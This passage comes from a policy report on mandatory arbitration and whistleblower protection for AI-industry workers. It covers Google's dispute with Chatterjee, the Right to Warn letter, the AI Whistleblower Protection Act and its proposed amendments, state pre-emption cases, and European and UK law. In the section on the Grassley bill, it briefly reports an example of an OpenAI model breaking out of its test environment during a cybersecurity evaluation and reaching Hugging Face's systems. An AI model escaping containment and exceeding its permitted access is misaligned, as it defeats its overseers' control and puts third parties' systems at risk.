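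Google disciplined Chatterjee in 2021. It later refused to publish a paper in which he and colleagues challenged the method, and fired him soon afterwards, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings*. Chatterjee says he had told the company he would take the matter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the board.

By 2023 Google had won the dismissal of some of Chatterjee's claims. An ordinary arbitration clause covers the two that remained: retaliation under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code and wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. If Google had kept and enforced its clause, Chatterjee might still have taken a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court, because he was alleging fraud at a public company. But he would have had to meet that law's short deadline, and an arbitrator would have decided his California claims.

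Google called the case "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". Judge Frederick Chung rejected that argument in a tentative ruling in July 2023, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). He reasoned that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct. He found that Chatterjee had alleged enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether there had been any fraud. Published accounts of the case report no trial, verdict or settlement.

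The public nevertheless quickly learned a good deal from the case. Less than eight weeks after Chatterjee sued, the court file contained two sworn declarations supporting Google's account. Courtney Laster, who worked in employee relations at Google, stated that Chatterjee had told her he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Jon Orwant described an internal review that found the experiments in the team's draft paper did not support its conclusions. Chatterjee's lawyers say a declaration in the case contains an admission that Google disciplined and then fired him for raising concerns about fraud.

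People on both sides of the scientific argument now cite the court file. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) uses Chatterjee's allegations to question the *Nature* paper. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to Markov, quotes the declarations and directs readers to one of them on the court's website. Neither side is neutral. Goldie and her co-authors are defending their own work, and they point out that Markov helped write the draft paper Google rejected. The publisher of Markov's article has since begun investigating the article's content and disclosures. Readers who trust neither side can look up the witnesses' sworn statements, which would hardly have been possible if the case had gone to private arbitration.

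Part of the story would have come out without the lawsuit. The New York Times reported the dismissal, and academics outside Google tested the method themselves. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in doubt, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. A year later *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors, who say the journal's inquiry cleared them. There is no evidence that the lawsuit prompted the inquiry. The lawsuit did make public the internal emails and the sworn responses to Chatterjee's account.

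### Why Google is an imperfect test

No published study appears to count lawsuits and arbitrations against Google before and after March 2019. A count of lawsuits alone could mislead. Suppose 20 Google workers a year sued and 30 filed for arbitration before the change, while 40 sued and 10 chose arbitration afterwards. Lawsuits would have doubled, but the total would have stayed at 50 disputes a year. The share visible in court would have risen from 40% to 80%.

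Even complete figures for Google couldn't show that the new policy caused a change. The activism that pushed the company to drop its clauses may also have made its workers more willing to sue. The company then hired heavily, went through a pandemic and laid off thousands of people, and the EFAA changed the law for harassment cases. A better study would compare Google with similar companies that kept their clauses over the same years. Researchers could count lawsuits in court records and arbitrations in the tables that California requires, then divide each count by the company's number of employees.

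Disputes can still end privately after a company drops the clause. Ryan Olohan, a former managing director at Google, sued in 2022 over alleged harassment and retaliation, and withdrew the suit in 2024 after an undisclosed settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Settles White Male Ex-Executive's Bias, Harassment Suit* (2024). The worker who sued over medical leave also settled, in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Ex-Employee End Job Bias Suit Over PTSD Accommodations* (2025)). Outsiders can read both workers' allegations but can't learn from the settlements whether they were true.

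### What AI workers have asked for instead

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have faced no comparable public protest over arbitration. One reason is probably that harassment drove the protests at Google, and the EFAA has since addressed that grievance. Another is probably that AI workers had a more urgent fight in 2024, when OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back equity they had already earned.

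In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks
- create an anonymous process for reporting concerns
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks

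None of the four requests concerns arbitration. The omission makes sense, because the signatories wanted to be free to speak, and an arbitration clause doesn't by itself stop anyone from speaking. But a clause does affect the last request, because if a worker thought OpenAI had broken a promise not to retaliate, an arbitrator would normally decide whether she was right.

Current employees may also have felt too exposed to make wider demands, because there were only 13 signatories, compared with 20,000 protesters at Google. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, four of them current OpenAI employees, according to AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers.

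Companies changed some of the terms that the letter and news coverage had criticised. Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees can report to government agencies. However, AIWI warns that the policy's protections may be voluntary commitments that a worker cannot enforce.

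AIWI has also campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to the technology news site The Information. An employee can learn from a published policy whom to warn and what the company has promised her, but the policy need not include where she can sue. In its description of a federal bill, AIWI calls forced arbitration "a common tool for keeping corporate misconduct private".

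Outside ratings can also fail to reflect whether a company requires arbitration. The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether they state that secrecy and non-disparagement terms cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. In the January 2026 scores that AIWI cites, Anthropic received ten out of ten. Google and OpenAI each received seven, although Google lets its employees take a retaliation claim to court and OpenAI generally requires arbitration.

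### Why employers keep the clauses

AI companies have said little publicly about why they keep arbitration clauses, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. A company worried about exposing trade secrets would also have reason to prefer a private hearing. Employers can also point to arbitration's faster decisions and lower legal costs.

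Class action waivers also give employers a financial reason to use arbitration clauses. Suppose an AI company underpays 500 data labellers by $2,000 each. A class action would put $1 million at stake. If the labellers have to bring claims individually and only ten do, their claims total $20,000. Based on the average in Colvin's data, arbitration fees might add about $110,000 if all ten cases reached an award, but the company would still risk far less than in a class action. Employers reply that class actions can push them to settle even weak claims because losing one would cost so much.

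A company that drops its arbitration clause while its competitors keep theirs also risks its reputation. Reporters can read the complaints its workers file in court, while similar disputes at the other companies stay private. Investors and job applicants could easily conclude that the company treats its staff worse. A law that applied to every employer would remove that disadvantage, and the bill Microsoft supported in 2017 would have done so for harassment claims.

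## What have lawmakers done about the clauses, and how far can they go?

Congress wrote the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), so it can exempt any dispute it chooses. It has done so for fraud reports in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) and for harassment cases in the Ending Forced Arbitration Act (EFAA), but not yet for warnings about AI. States have tried several times to restrict the clauses themselves, but courts have usually blocked those attempts.

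### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a House version, H.R. 3460. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to retaliate against employees and independent contractors, current or former, who report any of the following:

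- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system

A worker only has to reasonably believe that she is reporting one of these. She can report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act.

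Protection for reports of danger would change the most under the bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had seen this coming and told a government body, since she might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was about to break. Under the bill she wouldn't need to name one. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and the paper points out that courts have not required them to predict a catastrophe.

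If the company fires her, she first files a complaint with the US Department of Labor. She must show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. As under SOX, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. If she wins, she gets her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees.

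Workers who are slow to find a lawyer could lose their claims under the bill. It adopts the complaint procedure of the aviation whistleblower law, which gives a worker 90 days to file, half the time SOX allows. The bill's own time limits of three to ten years apply only to the later court action, which a worker can't bring without first complaining to the Labor Department. Devin Kim lost his job at xAI on 15 September 2025 and sued the following June. Had the bill been law, he would apparently have had to file a complaint with the department by mid-December 2025.

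Section 3(c) provides that no contract or condition of employment can waive or alter a worker's rights under the bill, "including by any agreement requiring a covered individual to engage in arbitration". A researcher who had accepted OpenAI's applicant agreement could therefore refuse to arbitrate her claim under the bill. OpenAI would have little ground to object, because its agreement already excludes claims that a federal statute expressly bars from arbitration.

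However, the wording is looser than the outright ban in SOX. Section 3(c) refers to agreements that require arbitration "prior to seeking relief" from the department or a court. An employer could argue that this forbids arbitration only as a first step, and that the contract applies again once the worker has filed her complaint. Most judges would probably reject that reading because it would leave the section with almost no purpose. But the bill also lacks the EFAA's rule that a court must decide whether the exemption applies, so a company with a delegation clause could try to have an arbitrator decide instead. Congress could fix both problems by copying one sentence from SOX and one from the EFAA.

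Bullock and Arnold note that the bill probably wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups, so a company could still fire an employee for sending a reporter the same test results she was free to send a senator. Section 3(c) covers only the rights that the bill creates, so a researcher's case could be split, as under SOX, with an arbitrator hearing her state-law claims and a jury hearing the rest.

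The bill also would not necessarily stop a company from buying a general release from a departing worker. Section 3(c), read literally, voids any waiver, but courts applying similar laws have generally let workers settle claims they already have. A worker could not waive her rights over future retaliation.

### Employers' objections and the proposed amendments

Twenty-two groups wrote in June 2025 to support the bill in a letter to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. One of them, the advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, argued in its *Sunday Read* that people who work on AI safety lack the kind of industry-specific whistleblower laws that cover workers in nuclear power and aviation.

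Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry at that time. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, gave the clearest statement of their worries. It warned clients that they might face complaints based on subjective concerns, such as a belief that an algorithm is biased or a safeguard is too weak. It also suggested that industry groups might comment on the bill's scope, because the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools as well as the companies that develop them.

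The concern about subjectivity is the weaker of the two. Other whistleblower laws protect reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and Fisher Phillips itself noted that the bill would not protect reports made in bad faith. The bill protects only reports inside the company and to officials, so the concern about trade secrets is less serious than it would be if workers could tell anybody.

The point about scope is fair, because the bill defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays for work, and the main products it leaves out are common ones with AI built in, such as word processors. Suppose one bank employee reports that a lending model illegally discriminates against Black applicants, and another reports that a human loan officer does. If the bank fires both, the first could take her claim under the bill to a jury, while the second might have to arbitrate. As more work involves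 AI, an exemption written with AI laboratories in mind would cover more ordinary employment disputes. An employer that thinks arbitration works well could reasonably object to Congress restricting it this way without debating arbitration in general.

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, want the bill to go further. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published the two organisations' proposed amendments in July 2026. Their main proposals are to:

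- delete the words about a company's failure to "appropriately respond", so that reporting a danger is enough
- protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law
- cover outside evaluators to whom a company gives access to its systems
- count lost equity when doubling a worker's back pay
- presume retaliation if the company punishes a worker within 90 days of her report
- treat withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship as retaliation
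- forbid contracts that discourage reporting, even if nobody enforces them
- protect public disclosure when official channels have failed, would be futile, or would be too slow for an imminent danger

Gitau and colleagues argue that the "appropriately respond" wording would make a worker prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could point to any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the bill did not protect her. They somewhat overstate the burden, since she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Still, if a laboratory answered a warning by adding a filter, a jury might have to decide whether an engineer could reasonably think the filter too weak, which is harder than deciding whether she had described a real danger.

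The equity proposal would matter a great deal at AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. An engineer who earns $560,000 a year, half of it in equity, would lose that much in a year out of work. Doubled back pay would give her $560,000 if it covers only salary, and $1.12 million if it also covers equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity, so a company could bargain hard over it.

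They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and criminal penalties for managers who knowingly retaliate. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined $50 million for a single act of retaliation, in addition to compensating the worker. A fine that large might deter retaliation, but it would also give the industry a reason to oppose a bill it had mostly left alone. None of the amendments would change the wording on arbitration.

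### The 2026 bills on frontier AI

The bill was not law in early December 2026. In July, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still showed the Senate version in committee, with no recorded activity. BillSponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a record last updated in January 2026, shows no votes on the House version.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Both houses would still have to accept the terms in the final text. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

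Lawmakers have also written broader bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It copied the arbitration ban from Grassley's bill almost word for word, but it defined an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law and left out dangers that break no law.

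The draft may still have protected reports of danger, because it also protected disclosures described in the whistleblower law for federal employees, which covers "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It would probably take years of litigation to settle whether that cross-reference protects an engineer at a private laboratory. The draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. It exempted laws that apply generally, so section 1102.5 would have survived.

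On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill dropped the draft's whistleblower section, including its ban on arbitration. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, called the omission odd because the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the government. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not protect her if the company found out and fired her.

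The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could still help workers indirectly if Grassley's bill also passed. It would require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Ignoring the framework would then break federal law, and Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reported the violation.

By early December there were three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would give a new regulator power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no whistleblower protection or limit on arbitration in any of them, though a short comparison could easily leave out a minor section.

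| Proposal | Reports it would protect | Effect on arbitration clauses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of federal law, dangers and security lapses | Voids them for claims under the bill | In committee; filed as a defence bill amendment in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Breaches of federal law, and possibly dangers | Voids them for claims under its whistleblower section | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
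| FRONTIER Act, July version | None | None | Sent to committee in July 2026; since revised |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | None reported | None reported | Proposed by early December 2026 |
| FAIR Act | None of its own | Voids them for all employment disputes | Passed the House in 2019 and 2022, never the Senate |

Whistleblower protection has not been the main demand of groups that campaign for AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for binding safety standards, independent audits and respect for state laws. They listed whistleblower protections among measures that deserve attention but are not part of their minimum demands. Even bills with strong support move slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had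 reached a full House vote.

### Should Congress ban the clauses for everyone?

The Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act, or FAIR Act, would end mandatory arbitration for every worker, including contractors. It would void agreements to arbitrate future employment, consumer, antitrust and civil rights disputes, along with class action waivers for those disputes. A court would decide whether the act applied. Union contracts could keep their arbitration systems, and any worker could still agree to arbitrate after a dispute arose.

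The House passed the FAIR Act by 225 votes to 186 in 2019 and by 222 to 209 in 2022, with almost no Republican support. The Senate has never voted on it. By contrast, the EFAA passed the House by 335 to 97 in 2022 and the Senate without a recorded vote. Members of Congress who support arbitration in general were able to accept an exception for sexual harassment, and they may also accept one for people who report AI dangers.

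Under the FAIR Act, Kim could take all five of his claims to court, regardless of which law protected which warning. Narrow exceptions lead to disputes about their limits. SpaceX and its former engineers, for example, have spent two years arguing over whether their case belongs in court or arbitration, largely because Congress exempted one kind of dispute but not others. A general ban would also protect recruiters and data labellers, who need the help more than a senior researcher does.

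Defenders of arbitration answer that a general ban would take away the cheaper forum that workers with small claims need. Such a worker could still propose arbitration after the dispute began, but her employer might well refuse if it expected her to give up without an inexpensive hearing. A worker with a strong claim for millions, on the other hand, will usually prefer a jury. Because each side tends to want arbitration in the cases where the other doesn't, voluntary arbitration could be rare.

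That is a serious argument for keeping employers bound to arbitrate if the worker asks, but it doesn't explain why the worker should be bound too. Congress could let workers choose between arbitration and court after a dispute arises and hold the company to their choice, which is roughly how the EFAA works for harassment. Employers would dislike this because they would pay arbitration fees for small claims and still face juries on large ones. Some might stop offering arbitration.

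For AI safety, a narrow exception would achieve most of what a general ban would if Congress wrote it broadly. The EFAA exempts a whole "case" from arbitration, while Grassley's bill exempts only the rights it creates. If the bill used the EFAA's word, a fired researcher could bring her state claims in court along with her federal one. Companies would object that workers could avoid arbitration by adding a weak safety claim to an ordinary pay dispute, much as SpaceX argued about harassment claims.

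Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January 2027, which would improve the FAIR Act's chances in the House. But most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto any bill that passes.

### Why a state cannot simply copy a ban

California could add the same ban to SB 53, its frontier AI law, in one sentence: no agreement may require arbitration of a retaliation claim under this law. An earlier court case involving convenience stores means the ban would almost certainly fail.

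Southland, the company behind 7-Eleven, included arbitration clauses in its franchise contracts. Some of its California store owners sued, partly under a state law that protected franchise owners and voided any waiver of its protections. California's highest court read that law to guarantee them a hearing in court. In *Southland v. Keating* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FAA applies in state as well as federal courts, and that a state can't require a court hearing for claims the parties agreed to arbitrate. The rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law is called pre-emption.

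Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that Congress in 1925 saw the FAA as a procedural rule for federal courts only. Some historians of the Act agree with her, and Justice Clarence Thomas has since taken the same view. But the majority's reading has stood for four decades, and states have to account for it.

A legislature can't necessarily avoid the problem by writing a law that doesn't mention arbitration. In a case about two women who had signed nursing home contracts for relatives under powers of attorney, Kentucky's highest court held that a power of attorney doesn't allow someone to give up another person's right to a court and a jury unless it says so specifically. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by seven votes to one in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017). Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that giving up a court and a jury is what defines arbitration, so the rule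 singled out arbitration without naming it. She added that states can't use such rules to stop people from forming arbitration agreements any more than they can refuse to enforce those agreements afterwards.

California's AB 51, passed in 2019, tried to stop employers from requiring workers, as a condition of employment, to give up a court hearing for claims under the state's discrimination law or Labor Code. It made this requirement a crime but, to avoid federal pre-emption, left signed arbitration agreements enforceable. The state could therefore prosecute a company for requiring an agreement that a judge would then uphold.

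In 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of AB 51. One of the three judges then changed his mind, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) the same panel ruled two to one that the FAA overrode the law. The majority held that punishing employers for obtaining an arbitration agreement discourages arbitration as effectively as refusing to enforce one. The dissenting judge thought the state was only making sure workers consented freely, since an employer could still offer arbitration to anyone who wanted it. A federal judge permanently blocked the law in January 2024.

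The ruling affects AI workers fairly directly. SB 53's whistleblower protections are part of the Labor Code, so AB 51 would have let safety staff at a frontier laboratory keep those claims out of mandatory arbitration. If the legislature now passed a version of AB 51 limited to catastrophic AI risk, a court would have no obvious reason to treat it differently, because the FAA has no exception for especially important subjects. A federal judge held in 2019 that the FAA also overrode New York's ban on mandatory arbitration of discrimination claims.

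Congress could give states back the power to exempt AI retaliation claims from the Federal Arbitration Act by adding a single clause to any of the frontier AI bills. California could then add the exemption to SB 53. None of the published proposals is known to contain such a clause.

### What states can still do

States have more control over what rights workers have than over where workers enforce them, and an arbitrator has to apply state law much as a judge would. California's SB 497 creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report. Gitau and colleagues borrowed their proposed presumption from this law. Kim says he sent xAI's legal department a written report less than two months before he lost his job. If the report counts as protected, he could rely on the presumption before a jury or an arbitrator.

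SB 53 leaves room for improvements of this kind. Two whistleblower lawyers point out in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the law doesn't expressly let a worker recover lost income or damages for distress. California could add both remedies without mentioning arbitration. It could also protect contractors and lower the threshold for catastrophic risk. These changes wouldn't open hearings to the public, but they would give companies more reason not to retaliate.

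Public officials can go to court even if the worker signed an arbitration clause. California's Labor Commissioner can ask a judge for a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to think an employer is breaking the law. Such an order might get a researcher her job back while her case continues. The legislature could fund a unit to seek such orders for AI workers and require it to publish its findings.

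However, the official has to act as a party. In *Preston v. Ferrer* (2008), a dispute between a television judge and his former manager, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an arbitration agreement overrides a state law sending a dispute to the Labor Commissioner for a decision. The Commissioner can sue a company over retaliation, but a worker bound by a valid arbitration clause can't insist that the Commissioner, rather than an arbitrator, hear her own claim.

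A state can also let workers sue on its behalf, as California's Private Attorneys General Act does. In *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed companies to send a worker's individual claim in such a case to arbitration, but let California keep its rule against contracts that waive the right to bring these suits altogether. The state could use the same method to enforce SB 53's transparency duties. An employee could then take a company's safety failures to court, though she might still have to arbitrate a dispute over her own dismissal.

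Disclosure rules may do the most to inform the public. California could add a column to the tables it requires from arbitration companies, showing whether the worker alleged retaliation for a safety report. The state could also require large AI developers to report each year how many such claims they received, in any forum, and how each ended. Maryland did something similar in 2018, when it required larger employers to report how many sexual harassment settlements they had made. A rule like that doesn't stop anybody from arbitrating, so it should be much easier to defend than AB 51. Companies might still argue that it burdens arbitration or forces them to speak.

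Rules on arbitration fees have had mixed results. California's late-payment law survived only after the state's highest court softened it. Limits on secrecy are also uncertain. A state's ban on contract terms that hide a public danger is more likely to survive in court if it covers all contracts, including settlements and exit papers as well as arbitration agreements. If a law applied only to confidential arbitration, employers could argue that privacy is a normal part of arbitration, and some federal judges have accepted that argument.

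### How Europe handles the same problem

Article 24 of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that no agreement or condition of employment, including "a pre-dispute arbitration agreement", can waive or limit the rights the directive gives. Its wording closely resembles that of SOX and Grassley's bill.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to reports that someone has broken the Act. Before then, the directive protected an AI worker only if her report concerned another area it covers, such as product safety or data protection. If an engineer in Paris now reported that her manager had tried to dodge testing required by the Act, as Kim alleges of his boss at xAI, the directive would protect her, and her employer could not use a clause signed before the dispute to force her claim into arbitration. Kim, who worked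 in California, would struggle to claim this protection because the directive works through member states' employment laws.

The directive is narrower than Grassley's bill because it protects reports of breaches of the law, including conduct that defeats a law's purpose, but not warnings about a danger that no rule addresses. It is also broader, because it can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the public faces an imminent danger. AIWI's proposed amendment on public disclosure is very similar to this provision.

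Article 24 changed less in Europe than a similar rule would change in the United States, because companies in countries such as France and Germany could already seldom use American-style clauses. France gives its labour courts exclusive power over most individual employment disputes, and Germany allows employment arbitration only in narrow circumstances.

The United Kingdom left the EU before it had to carry out the directive, so it relies on an older law. Section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that stops a worker from taking a claim under the Act to an employment tribunal, a specialised court for workplace disputes. The main exception is for settlements, though a worker who settles privately must first get independent advice. Once a dispute exists, a worker can also agree to arbitrate certain claims under a scheme run by Acas, the public conciliation service.

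Krista Bates van Winkelhof, a partner at the London law firm Clyde & Co, reported that the head of a Tanzanian firm she worked with had admitted paying bribes. Clyde & Co later expelled her. When she brought a tribunal claim, the firm asked the High Court to halt it because her partnership agreement required arbitration. The court refused in 2011 because section 203 made the clause void to the extent that it blocked her claim. Three years later, the UK Supreme Court held that partners in firms like hers count as workers under the whistleblowing law.

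British law also protects a warning that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if no law has been broken, as long as the worker reasonably believes she is acting in the public interest. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London who lost her job over such a warning could therefore bring her claim in a tribunal, whatever her contract required. If an American laboratory gave its London staff its standard arbitration clause, the clause could not block such a claim, though it might still cover a dispute over shares.

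Tribunals normally hear evidence in public, and since 2017 the government has put their judgments online, where anyone can search them by company. The written reasons often describe emails and meetings in detail and name the managers involved. A judge can anonymise people or close part of a hearing, for example to protect national security.

At the start of a case, however, outsiders see less than they would in an American court. The tribunal doesn't publish the claim form, and a reporter usually has to apply to read it. Workers must also contact Acas before bringing most claims, and their talks with the service are confidential. If the London researcher settled a week before her hearing, the public record might contain only a short judgment noting that she had withdrawn her claim. In California, anyone could have read her complaint from the day she filed it.
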